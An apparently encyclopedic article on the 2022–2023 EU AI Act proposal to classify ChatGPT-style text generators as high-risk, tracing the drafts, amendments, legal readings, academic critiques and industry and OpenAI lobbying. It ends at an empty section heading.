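# The 2023 proposal to classify ChatGPT-style text generators as high-risk under the EU AI Act

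## The first versions of the rule, written before ChatGPT

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had to agree on a text. Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left S&D group, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, were Parliament's co-rapporteurs, the members who draft its position on a law and negotiate it. In February 2023 they circulated a text that put certain AI text generators on the Act's list of high-risk systems. The entry was gone by late April, and Parliament instead adopted separate duties for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

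The co-rapporteurs had proposed a high-risk entry for text generators in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. At that stage they were concerned about machine-written text that readers would think a person had written. The idea therefore did not begin as a response to ChatGPT, although the timing of the 2023 entry makes it look like one.

### Risk levels and Annex III

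The Commission's proposal imposed the heaviest duties on the systems able to do the most harm. It banned a few practices, such as public authorities scoring citizens' trustworthiness. Companies could sell high-risk systems, the next tier down, only if the systems met a list of requirements. Lighter rules required only transparency, and applied to systems that interact with people, recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric traits, and to systems that generate or manipulate images, audio or video. All other systems had no new obligations. A chatbot's maker had to ensure that customers knew they were talking to a machine, but the transparency rules for generated content did not cover text, so a newspaper could have printed a machine-written article without disclosing it.

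A system could count as high-risk if it was a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covered. It could also count if its use was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure such as roads and water supply, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration and asylum, and the courts. The Commission judged these stand-alone systems "in the light of their intended purpose", weighing how severe and how probable the harm could be. *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022) reprints the Commission's wording beside its own. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider, the company that develops the system and places it on the market, offers it. The same ranking software would therefore be high-risk if its provider sold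 it for screening job applications, but not if it sold it for sorting holiday photographs. The Commission could add uses to the annex later, but only within the eight areas.

### What a high-risk provider had to do

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to identify and analyse its risks, and train and test it on data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The provider also had to write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give users instructions, make human oversight possible, and set up a quality management system with written policies and procedures. The system then had to pass a conformity assessment against all these requirements. If it passed, the provider signed a declaration of conformity, kept it available to the authorities for ten years, affixed the CE mark used on toys and appliances, and entered the system in a public EU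 database. Once the system was on the market, the provider had to monitor it, correct faults and report serious incidents.

Some duties applied to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work (called the "user" in early drafts). Deployers had to follow the instructions, monitor how the system ran, keep the logs they controlled, and suspend use if a risk appeared.

The Commission proposed fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that was higher. For a breach of the data requirements, the limits rose to €30 million or 6 per cent. Parltrack, a site that republishes parliamentary records, gives these figures in *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a list of his amendments.

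The requirement that data be free of errors would have been especially hard to meet for a text generator, because no one can show that a large body of collected writing has none. In their draft, the co-rapporteurs softened the requirement for all high-risk systems, so that data had to be free of errors only to "the best extent possible".

### From a draft to Parliament's position

Parliament gave the AI Act to two committees jointly, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties, justice and home affairs. In a joint procedure, the co-rapporteurs write a draft report with the amendments they want to make to the Commission's proposal. Other committee members then table their own amendments. The co-rapporteurs negotiate with the political groups, the party alliances in Parliament, and circulate compromise texts that merge competing amendments. The committees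 vote on the result, and then the full Parliament votes. The plenary vote sets the position Parliament takes into the trilogue, the closed negotiation with the Council and the Commission. Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* dates the committees' report to 22 May 2023, the plenary debate to 13 June and the vote to 14 June.

The draft report of 20 April 2022 came at the start of Parliament's process and represented the views of its two co-rapporteurs. It is easily mistaken for Parliament's position because a draft report is written as the resolution that Parliament will later vote on, and its opening lines already describe Parliament as adopting its position. *European Parliament adopts its position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), published on the German legal site CR-online, accurately reproduces the co-rapporteurs' explanatory statement but presents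 it as the position of the whole Parliament, more than a year before Parliament had one. The error seems to come from taking the opening lines literally.

### The April 2022 draft report

The draft contained 309 amendments, which the co-rapporteurs said covered the points on which they "could easily agree". Several added systems to Annex III, including those that shape children's development, influence or count votes, triage emergency patients, or help decide who can have health or life insurance. Amendment 297 added a new heading, "Other applications", with two items: deepfakes, here meaning audio or video that convincingly imitates a real person, and AI-written text (the "text-generation entry").

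The text-generation entry covered any system intended to produce "complex text content" from "limited human input" that "would falsely appear to a person to be human-generated and authentic". Its examples were news and opinion articles, novels, scripts and scientific articles. The draft set no threshold for "limited" input or "complex" text, and it allowed no exceptions, so a program for drafting novels was treated the same as one for fabricating news.

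A new recital (one of the numbered paragraphs that set out the reasons for an EU law) justified this on the grounds that such systems, which it called "AI authors", could manipulate people, deceive them, or expose them to "built-in biases or inaccuracies". The first two dangers depend largely on whether readers know that a machine wrote the text, but text labelled as machine-written can still be biased. The entry nevertheless covered only text that would pass as human. In the explanatory statement, Benifei and Tudorache based their case on the "potential for deception" alone, and argued that deepfakes and "editorial content written by AI" should face both the transparency rules and the conformity requirements for high-risk systems. They added that high-risk systems were neither prohibited nor undesirable, and that compliance would help them succeed on the European market.

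The transparency half of this plan appeared in a separate article of the draft, on deployers. Users who had a system generate complex text from limited human input had to disclose clearly, every time a person was exposed to the text, that it was artificial. The Commission had not included such a duty for written text. The duty was broader than the text-generation entry because it applied even to text that would not have fooled anyone. It did not cover private use, because the draft defined a user as someone acting in the course of a professional activity.

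The draft did not settle whether the high-risk entry applied to a system that automatically added a clear label to every article. A labelled article no longer passes as human work, so the provider could have argued that the entry did not cover its system.

The entry also differed from most others in Annex III, which cover settings where a system helps to decide something about a person, such as a loan, a school place or an asylum claim. The text-generation entry covered a kind of output and could apply in any trade that publishes writing, so it needed a new heading. It was also harder to judge whether a system was high-risk in the usual way, by looking at where someone would use it.

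### The committee debate and general-purpose AI

The two committees discussed the draft on 11 May 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*, Tudorache defended a broad definition of AI by arguing that a narrow one would leave gaps. The news agency listed systems able to write "informative or scientific articles" among the additions to the high-risk list, though in English it called them "AI Office" systems, evidently a mistranslation of "AI authors".

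Two members of the centre-right EPP group urged caution. Axel Voss of Germany wanted Parliament to weigh the pros and cons "so as not to hinder the development of AI", and to concentrate on autonomous systems. Deirdre Clune of Ireland said that people in industry and universities found some definitions hard to interpret, and asked for a review. As Agence Europe reported them, neither remark was specifically about the text-generation entry. *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, a first reaction from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on automated decision-making, discussed biometric surveillance, predictive policing and the public database, but not the text-generation entry. These two accounts are limited evidence, but they suggest that the entry drew little attention that spring.

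General-purpose AI, which can serve many uses and has no single purpose fixed by its provider, came up separately in the debate. Tudorache rejected arguments, particularly from the Council, for excluding certain types of AI from the law, but he also assured companies making general-purpose systems that they "need not worry" and would bear no regulatory burden. The explanatory statement had also opposed any exclusion in advance, "including general purpose AI", and had suggested that providers unable to meet an obligation could agree to share responsibility with users. But Open Future, a European digital-policy organisation, noted that the draft contained no amendments on general-purpose AI.

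The omission mattered for the text-generation entry because of the words "intended to be used". A company selling an automatic news writer plainly intends it to write news, but a company whose model can write news, computer code, poems and customer emails could say it intends none of these in particular. The April draft didn't address that argument, and the people writing it had little reason to while they were thinking of software built to do an author's job.

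### Two amendments in June 2022

The co-rapporteurs filed the next versions separately, among roughly three thousand amendments dated 13 June 2022 that committee members tabled. Amendment 3237 was Tudorache's. Amendment 3238 is recorded under Benifei's name, and Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists it with identical wording under the name of Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese member of the same S&D group as Benifei. Both amendments kept the core of the April entry, including all five examples, but their exemptions differed.

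Tudorache exempted systems "used exclusively for content that undergoes human review", but only if a person or organisation established in the EU was also liable for the publication or held editorial responsibility for it. Press law similarly lets readers hold someone accountable for an article, regardless of who drafted it.

Benifei and Leitão-Marques's version exempted content that formed part of an "evidently artistic, creative or fictional and analogous work". The test was again deception, on the assumption that nobody is misled by a novel that is plainly a novel. Novels and scripts remained on the list of examples, but the exception would have covered most of them.

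The results were nearly opposite for the most obvious cases. The table assumes that the system was built for the task and that its output would pass as human.

| Use of the system | April 2022 draft | Amendment 3237 (Tudorache) | Amendment 3238 (Benifei and Leitão-Marques) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, all checked by an editor, from an EU publisher that answers for them | High-risk | Exempt | High-risk |
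| Novels sold as fiction, with no human review | High-risk | High-risk | Exempt |
| Scientific articles that nobody checks | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

Tudorache accepted an artistic exception for deepfakes. Under his amendment, a film-maker could show a living politician saying invented words in an evidently fictional film, but a program that wrote the script unsupervised would still be high-risk. Benifei and Leitão-Marques treated text and video alike. They also wanted to extend the annex's item on police tools for detecting deepfakes to cover tools for detecting AI-written text, which would make those high-risk too.

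Either exception would have been hard for a provider to rely on. A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it, so it needs to know the classification by then, but human review and the kind of work produced depend on what customers do later. A supplier to a single newsroom could require human review in its contract. A text generator open to the public would no longer have qualified for Tudorache's exception once some users published without checking, because of the word "exclusively". Benifei's exception would have covered the same system's short stories but not its news reports. OpenAI objected to the proposed classification that same year, before it had released ChatGPT.

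## The February 2023 text and which systems it would have covered

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that OpenAI sent its objection to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. In a white paper, OpenAI argued that the April 2022 wording could make its language model GPT-3 "inherently high-risk" because the model was "theoretically capable" of producing text that passes as human. But the wording covered systems "intended to be used" for such text, and a provider may not intend everything its system can do. Much of the argument in 2023 was about this difference between what a system can do and what its provider offers it for.

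### The compromise text of 6 February 2023

On 6 February 2023 Benifei and Tudorache circulated a compromise version of Annex III, hoping to close Parliament's negotiations within days, according to PYMNTS's summary of a report by the Brussels news site Euractiv. Luca Bertuzzi, Euractiv's reporter, called the new item a "residual category" for generative AI systems like ChatGPT. He wrote that AI-generated text that people might take for human work was "at risk" unless a human reviewed it and a person or organisation was legally liable for it. Aleksandr Tiulkanov, who writes a newsletter on AI regulation, reprinted this description in *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage* (2023).

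The co-rapporteurs made many other changes to the annex. Biometric Update's *New compromise amendments for EU AI Act high-risk areas* reports that they extended the biometric heading to apps such as Lensa, which makes avatars from a person's face, and added systems that automate decisions to dismiss workers.

Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act*, a post on the blog of the law firm Covington, quotes the text-generation entry from a draft dated 15 February. *Legal and Ethical Aspects of ChatGPT*, a post on the site AI-Regulation, has practically identical wording from an undated compromise text. Bertuzzi's description fits both, so the version of 6 February was probably the same or very close. The entry covered AI systems that met four conditions:

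- their provider intended them to generate text;
- they did so "on the basis of limited human input";
- the result was "complex text content", with the same five examples as in 2022, among them news articles and novels;
- the text "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic".

An exception applied to systems "used exclusively for content that undergoes human review", provided that a person or organisation held liability or editorial responsibility for the publication.

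The February text was almost identical to Tudorache's amendment 3237 of June 2022. The main difference was that the liable or responsible person no longer had to be "established in the Union". A tool that wrote articles for a New York magazine, with editors checking every line, would have been exempt under the February text but high-risk under amendment 3237 unless someone in the EU was liable or responsible for the articles.

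The February text dropped Benifei's 2022 exemption for plainly artistic or fictional text. It kept an artistic exemption in the neighbouring item on deepfakes, and the co-rapporteurs also narrowed that item to audio or video that would "falsely appear to be authentic". The text therefore kept amendment 3237's stricter treatment of written fiction.

The draft was not public, and many of the people who discussed it had only summaries. PYMNTS and the IAPP's *EU Parliament considers compromise amendments to AI Act* both described text that people could mistake for human work as high-risk, but left out the exception. Sasdelli's *Artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the law firm Bird & Bird, referred to systems that generate complex texts "without human oversight", but left out the condition that the text pass as human. None of these summaries mentioned the provider's intention, and each made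 the entry look broader than it was.

### Five systems under the February wording

The table applies the entry to five cases. It describes Grammarly as a tool that predicts and corrects text and GitHub Copilot as one that generates code, as critics of the entry did at the time.

| System | Does it meet the conditions? | Does the exception apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a chat window | Unclear: it has no single intended purpose, and its user knows that a machine wrote the text | No: nobody ensures that users review everything | Unclear |
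| A news site's system that writes and posts articles unattended | Yes, at least if the articles carry no label | No | High-risk |
| A newspaper's writing tool, with an editor checking every article | Yes | Yes, if the tool has no other use | Exempt |
| Grammarly | No: the user supplies most of the text | Not needed | Outside the entry |
| GitHub Copilot | Probably not: it writes code | Not needed | Probably outside the entry |

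The news site is the easiest case only if it runs a system built to write news. If it instead connects a general model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to its publishing software, the combined system is plainly for writing news, and the site might count as its provider. The wording doesn't settle whether the model's developer would also have had to treat the model as high-risk.

The newspaper's position also depends on which tool it uses. If the editor drafts articles with ChatGPT, checking them carefully does not change ChatGPT's classification, because of the word "exclusively".

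It is unclear whether the entry would have covered Copilot. Computer code is a kind of text, and a short comment can be enough to produce a lot of it. But all five examples in the entry are texts meant for people to read, and it is hard to see what it would mean for code to falsely appear "authentic". A Copilot-like tool that also wrote articles would have come closer to being covered.

The February text still set no threshold for "limited" input. A one-line request for an opinion article surely counts as limited. A user who supplies notes, rejects three drafts and dictates half the final paragraphs contributes much more, but uses the same system, and the provider cannot know beforehand how much each user will contribute.

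The draft also contained a condition that the table leaves out. According to Inside Privacy, a system on the Annex III list would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. An unattended site that published only match reports might have been exempt on that ground. The condition narrowed the entry, but providers would have had to make one more judgement before they knew their duties.

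### The dispute between Grady and Tiulkanov

Patrick Grady (2023) attacked the proposal on 13 February in *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He argued that legislators were imposing expensive duties out of panic on chatbots that write recipes and poems and summarise documents. He also said that the proposal ignored differences between uses, since invented content is harmful in a scientific journal but not in a novel. The tools he expected it to catch included Grammarly, GitHub Copilot, the marketing tool Prose Media, the speech-writing tool Speechmate and Bloomberg's Brief Analyzer, which litigators use to summarise documents.

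Grady makes a good point about novels, which the February entry listed beside scientific articles with no exception for fiction. His list of tools is much less convincing. Grammarly fails the condition of limited input, and Copilot probably fails the condition about complex text. Speechmate fits the entry better, since an audience will usually take a speech for the speaker's own work, and the exception for reviewed publications does not suit speeches well. *Legal and Ethical Aspects of ChatGPT* quotes the entry in full but still reads it broadly. It gives a very similar list, adding AutoML, a name for tools that automate the building of machine-learning models, and does not check the tools against each condition.

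Tiulkanov replied that ChatGPT, Grammarly and similar tools were "obviously out of scope". He had not seen the February text. He searched for its source, found amendments 3237 and 3238 from June 2022, and concluded that these were probably what Bertuzzi had described. The February entry kept the core of both amendments, so most of his reasoning also applies to it.

Tiulkanov gave two reasons. A person who types a request into ChatGPT knows that a machine is answering, so the text cannot falsely appear to that person to be written by a human. That person also sees the text before anyone else and decides whether to use it, which he counted as human review.

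The first reason depends on what "a person" means. If it meant only the system's operator, the entry would have covered almost nothing, because whoever sets up an automatic news site knows that a machine writes the articles. The examples are all things that people publish, so the phrase must include readers. Tiulkanov could still have argued for a narrower reading, which the wording allows but does not require. On that reading, an automatic site differs from ChatGPT because it shows machine-written text directly to unsuspecting readers, whereas any deception with ChatGPT is a later act by the user. He came close to saying this when he called a user's misrepresentation "another matter".

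The second reason fails because of the word "exclusively". Users see the text, but many paste it in after a glance without reviewing it. The exception also required someone to be liable or editorially responsible for the publication, a condition Tiulkanov quoted but did not apply to ChatGPT. One of his readers commented that a chat window might be out of scope but that the future lay in automated applications built on ChatGPT-like engines. Such applications can send out text without anyone seeing it first.

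OpenAI would have had a better defence in the words "intended to be used", which Grady's reading leaves out. It could have argued that ChatGPT was not intended for passing off machine-written articles as human. If that defence had succeeded, ChatGPT might have fallen outside a category that Euractiv described as covering systems like it. The defence would have been weaker if OpenAI had advertised the chatbot for writing articles.

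Tiulkanov also relied on the Council's position of December 2022. Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) explains that the Council wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the relevant decision or action, and to have the Commission clarify that phrase within a year of the law's entry into force. Tiulkanov took the phrase to cover any system whose output a human may change or discard. That was a generous reading, and in any case Parliament had not agreed to the Council's text.

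Tiulkanov still objected to the entry, because almost anything could fall under its new heading, "Other applications". He warned that the Commission would be able to use the heading to make new kinds of AI high-risk without going back to Parliament and the Council, and that developers would lose legal certainty. This objection would have applied even if everyone had agreed that the entry did not cover ChatGPT.

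### A list of uses and a tool without a fixed use

Other critics thought better drafting would not have solved the problem, because Annex III classifies systems by their use and a general-purpose model has no fixed use. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, an essay published on 16 February, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) pointed out that the user of a generative AI system, not the provider, decides what it is for.

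They saw two bad outcomes. If the high-risk duties begin only when someone puts a model to a high-risk use, they begin too late, because biased data or privacy violations in the model will already have spread to many applications. The Council's text even let providers of general-purpose AI avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. But if every generative system is high-risk because someone might use it that way, the law regulates far too much.

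Helberger and Diakopoulos therefore proposed a separate "general-risk" category with duties suited to such models. Those duties could address gaps in the existing data rules, such as whether a developer had used writers' and artists' work without permission or payment. They also wanted providers of very large generative models to regularly monitor and reduce risks to society, as the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required of the largest platforms and search engines. Regulators would check the contract terms between providers and users, since companies such as OpenAI were already deciding for themselves which uses needed extra care.

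They criticized the text-generation entry itself for treating a lack of authenticity as the main danger. A user who follows ChatGPT's mistaken legal advice is harmed just as much despite knowing that it came from a machine.

ALLAI (2023), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, thought that the Act's existing structure could accommodate general-purpose systems. In April it proposed borrowing the idea of "reasonably foreseeable use" from EU product-safety law. Providers of these systems would have had to anticipate how people were likely to use them and classify them accordingly. They could no longer have argued that they intended no particular use. However, many uses of ChatGPT are foreseeable, including some high-risk ones, so the test would tend towards the over-regulation that Helberger and Diakopoulos feared.

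Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) discuss the February proposal in the 5 April version of their working paper, *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*. They wanted the law to focus on specific high-risk applications and leave the pre-trained model largely alone. They wrote that analysing every possible high-risk use of a versatile model "seems to border on the impossible", and that only the richest companies could afford to try. Under their approach, a company that adapted a model to rank job applicants would carry the main duties for that use.

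The best-known example Hacker and colleagues gave against Parliament's proposal is a birthday invitation. Two busy parents use ChatGPT to write the text and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make the picture, then send the invitation to their daughter's friends without checking it properly. Hacker and colleagues concluded that both systems would be high-risk even though nobody was in danger. They were working from press reports, and the example fits the actual wording poorly. Stable Diffusion makes still images, and neither the text entry nor the deepfake item covered those. A few lines inviting children to a party are also hardly "complex text content". Hacker's group considered the Council's filter too, and held that an invitation written wholly by AI was central to the parents' action and so not "purely accessory", which is roughly the opposite of Tiulkanov's reading. Parliament's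 own filter was based on significant harm, and a party invitation poses none.

Their stronger objection is that, under the exception, the provider bore the duties but the user decided whether to review the text. This objection also applied to the 2022 version.

They also feared that the exception would benefit the wrong people. An authoritarian government's troll farm could have staff approve each post in a hate campaign, and this review would not reduce the harm. ChatGPT's status would not have changed, because it has many other users, but a system built only for the campaign might have qualified for the exception. Requiring the responsible person to be established in the EU, a condition the February text dropped, would have offered some protection.

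Grady had wanted to leave misinformation to existing laws such as the Digital Services Act, but Hacker and colleagues found that this Act did not apply to large generative models themselves and proposed extending its core rules on harmful content to them. They also admitted that it would be difficult to move duties from developers to the companies that use their models, because those companies may be small and many high-risk requirements concern training data and testing that only the developer can document. Helberger and Diakopoulos gave a similar reason for placing duties on providers from the start. Hacker and colleagues proposed making developers cooperate with the companies they allowed to deploy their models, using confidentiality agreements and court orders to protect trade secrets.

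## Opposition from political groups and industry

Members of Parliament and technology companies also objected to the duties, but many of them were arguing about a different proposal, the Council's plan to apply high-risk rules to models like the one behind ChatGPT. The best-known joint statement from industry was about the Council's plan.

### Two ways to make ChatGPT high-risk

The Commission had left general-purpose AI out of its 2021 proposal. According to Council minutes quoted in DataEthics' *Corporate Europe*, a summary of research on lobbying, it did so because it saw no need for a definition "as only high-risk use is regulated". In 2022 France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed that general-purpose systems face lighter requirements than high-risk systems, relying on companies' internal checks.

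In December 2022, the member states agreed on a text that applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems and left the Commission to settle the harder questions later, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying in the EU. Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) reports that the text covered general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ones. The text defined general-purpose systems as those that the provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or speech, in many contexts. Critics thought this definition was too vague and feared that the duties would expose open-source projects to legal liability.

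| | Parliament's text-generation entry | The Council's rule on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Systems intended to write complex text that would pass as human | Systems with many possible uses that might become part of a high-risk system |
| Duties | All the high-risk duties | Some of them, after the Commission had specified how they applied |
| Exception | Humans review all the content, and someone answers for its publication | The provider excludes all high-risk uses in its instructions |

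Parliament's entry would have covered a program built only to write and post news articles, but the Council's rule would not, because such a program has a single purpose. The Council's rule would have covered OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which has many uses, but Parliament's entry would not, because DALL-E does not generate text. It was unclear whether Parliament's entry covered ChatGPT. The Council's rule probably would have, unless OpenAI excluded high-risk uses.

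Helberger and Diakopoulos described the two proposals as separate changes in February 2023, but some later accounts merged them. Table.Media's news item *AI Act* (26 April 2023) reported that Parliament's draft did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk "per se", and that the co-rapporteurs had deleted "a corresponding entry" from Annex III. The February entry had never covered general-purpose systems as such. Corporate Europe Observatory likewise writes that Parliament moved away from high-risk requirements for "all general purpose AI systems", a far broader category than the entry covered.

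### The disagreement in Parliament

Benifei and Tudorache wanted the February entry to limit large disinformation campaigns, according to The European Conservative, a magazine that drew on reporting by Politico. In 2022 they had stressed the danger that readers would mistake machine-written articles for human ones. ChatGPT made the quantity of such text a more pressing concern, because propagandists no longer needed to pay writers. A duty to label machine-written text would do little to stop people who wanted to deceive readers, because they would ignore it. The high-risk duties would have applied to developers, who are easier to find and would have had to assess the risks before selling their systems. But this would have helped only if the entry covered the tools that propagandists used, and it was unclear whether it covered ChatGPT.

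Axel Voss, the German EPP member who had urged caution in May 2022, objected that the proposal "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The proposal's inclusion of novels supports his objection, although the draft's condition of significant harm partly addressed it.

The European Conservative attributes a similar objection to "mostly center-right MEPs" but names none of them, which is too little to establish a position for the EPP as a group. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported in April 2023 that the group opposed a different measure, a ban on AI tools for general monitoring of people's communications. Voss did not want to leave generative AI unregulated. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, he proposed making companies ask rights holders for permission.

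Svenja Hahn, a German member of Renew, negotiated on the law for her group as a shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee. After the committees voted on 11 May 2023, she said that Parliament's position "defies conservative surveillance wishes and left-wing fantasies of over-regulation". Renew Europe's *AI regulation landscape* (2023) includes the statement, as does ALDE Party's *Svenja Hahn liberals make mark on AI Act*, which also cites the controversy over ChatGPT as a reason the law was timely. The text she praised no longer contained the text-generation entry, but her remark about the left is poor evidence of her view of that entry, because Tudorache, a member of her own group, had helped to write it.

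Hahn and Tudorache, two of Renew's main negotiators, signed many of the same June 2022 amendments, but Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* does not include amendment 3237, Tudorache's version of the text-generation entry. Hahn may have had no view on that entry. The two clearly disagreed about how much employment software Annex III, the high-risk list, should cover. Tudorache wanted it to cover systems that make decisions about promotion and dismissal or "assist in making" them, according to Parltrack's list of his amendments. Hahn wanted it to cover only systems that decide autonomously or "materially influence" the decision.

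Kim van Sparrentak of the Netherlands, the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur in the same committee, welcomed Parliament's call for "strict and binding rules for models like ChatGPT or Dall-E" in *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies*, a Greens/EFA press release on the June 2023 vote. By then the co-rapporteurs had dropped the entry, and she was praising the duties on models that had replaced it. Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* reports that some members, whom it does not name, preferred to handle general-purpose AI in a separate law.

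Negotiations took longer than the co-rapporteurs had hoped. A five-hour meeting on 13 February ended without agreement, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah's *AI vs EU* (2023). Benifei told Reuters that he had to talk to "some 20 MEPs every time". Members disagreed about several parts of the Act, so there is no reason to blame the delay on the text-generator entry alone.

Some critics outside Parliament thought the entry covered too little. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Politico it was "not great to just put text-making systems on the high-risk list", because other general-purpose systems also posed risks. He was in effect asking for an approach closer to the Council's.

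### Industry's case for putting the duties on deployers

On 27 September 2022, ten industry associations led by the software trade body BSA (2022) urged the EU institutions to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. They said that including it would abandon the Act's focus on risk, place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI", harm open-source development and slow the uptake of AI in Europe. BSA's announcement does not mention the text-generation entry.

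The groups supported the Act's aims and asked the EU only to drop the general-purpose proposals, although Morrison (2022) wrote in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* that they wanted the EU to dismiss the Act altogether. Matteo Quattrocchi of BSA argued that the law should divide responsibilities more clearly between developers and deployers and give each duty to whoever was best placed to carry it out.

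Microsoft and Google similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that deliberately put AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems, Perrigo reports. At a Politico event that Google funded in April 2022, Google's vice-president Marian Croak said that general-purpose models should not have to meet the planned high-risk rules. Microsoft saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, according to DataEthics. At a meeting in March 2023, Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through a freedom of information request.

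A general-purpose model's developer often cannot know how risky a particular use will be. OpenAI, for example, said it would not support a customer that used GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support one that used it to suggest wording for a job advert, which a person would then check. The Commission had followed the same reasoning when it classified stand-alone systems by their intended purpose. Open-source developers have a further difficulty, since they may have no contract with the people who use their models and no way to monitor them.

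The argument is weaker where the harm comes from the model itself, because only the developer can document the training data, as Hacker and colleagues acknowledged. AlgorithmWatch argued that developers should not be able to pass on responsibility for how people use their systems. BSA's own test favours shared duties, because the deployer knows how the system is used while the developer knows the data. Microsoft and Google had an obvious interest in leaving the duties to their customers, but that does not make their point about risk wrong.

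Industry's complaint applies more directly to the Council's rule than to Parliament's text-generation entry, because the Council's rule was based on what people might do with a model, while the entry depended on the provider's intention to produce a particular kind of text. The complaint still applies in part to the entry, because the entry's exception depended on what customers did.

Industry groups also made requests to Parliament in early 2023 that were general enough to cover the text-generation entry along with much else. Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament* reports that the fourteen, including BSA, the car makers' association ACEA and the retail body EuroCommerce, asked Parliament not to depart too far from the Commission's original proposal. In March, startup and AI associations called for "a pragmatic and proportional approach"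 to defining high-risk systems in Adigital's *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act* (2023). Some technology companies went further, according to Daily Sabah, and suggested that firms should decide for themselves whether the rules applied to them, which would have let a company with a risky product avoid the duties.

Governments outside the EU also lobbied. The U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper* (2022), an informal position paper, responded to the Council's September 2022 draft, which did not contain Parliament's entry on text generators.

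### OpenAI's white paper

In its September 2022 white paper, OpenAI discussed both proposals in separate sections and asked for the text-generation entry to be dropped. Three of its employees had met Commission officials in Brussels that June. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo obtained, they worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. A Commission source told him that OpenAI did not explain at the meeting "what good regulation should look like", though the company did so later in the white paper.

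In its section on general-purpose AI, OpenAI criticised a draft from the Council. The draft exempted a provider from the duties if it excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI said this could reward companies for not looking for misuse, because a provider that studied how people misused its model would find such reasons and lose the exemption, while a less careful competitor could keep it. OpenAI proposed exempting providers that excluded high-risk uses, regularly assessed possible misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

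OpenAI had identified a real flaw in the draft, and its solution would also have suited the company, which said it already took such measures. When Perrigo showed the paper to Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now, Leufer summed up the company's position as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI's proposal set conditions, but a provider that met them would have avoided the duties the Council wanted to impose.

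In its section on the text-generation entry, OpenAI responded to the April 2022 version, although Tudorache and Benifei had both proposed exceptions in June. OpenAI suggested relying on Article 52, the Act's transparency rules, "instead of adding these additional clauses to Annex III". It said it already prohibited companies building on its models from misleading users about AI-generated content. It argued that Article 52 could require providers to take measures such as watermarking content or keeping a way to confirm that their system had produced it.

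A disclosure requirement was a reasonable answer to the co-rapporteurs' original concern. If the main danger is that readers mistake a machine's article for a person's, a label addresses it more directly than a quality management system does. Article 52 did not yet cover generated text and would have had to change, but OpenAI accepted that it could be "amended if deemed appropriate". Disclosure would still have done little about organised disinformation.

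The white paper also made the entry look broader than it was. OpenAI's quotation started at "text content", omitting the conditions about intention, limited input and complexity. The company then warned that DALL-E could be classified as high-risk along with GPT-3, but DALL-E made still images, which the proposed items did not cover. In a footnote elsewhere, OpenAI said it might not need a conformity assessment because it mainly provided general-purpose systems.

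After Parliament adopted its position without the entry, Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." It is hard to credit the white paper with that result, because OpenAI had sent it to Commission and Council officials, while the entry came from Parliament, and the co-rapporteurs proposed the entry again five months later. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers.

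Leufer saw a closer match between OpenAI's requests and another part of the Act. OpenAI had asked for the high-risk list to exclude tools that only help people draft job descriptions or exam questions. Parliament later added an exemption that he said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI" on systems that merely assist human decisions. Hahn had sought a similar limit for employment software in June 2022, before OpenAI sent its paper, so the idea already had support in Parliament.

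### MEPs' declared meetings

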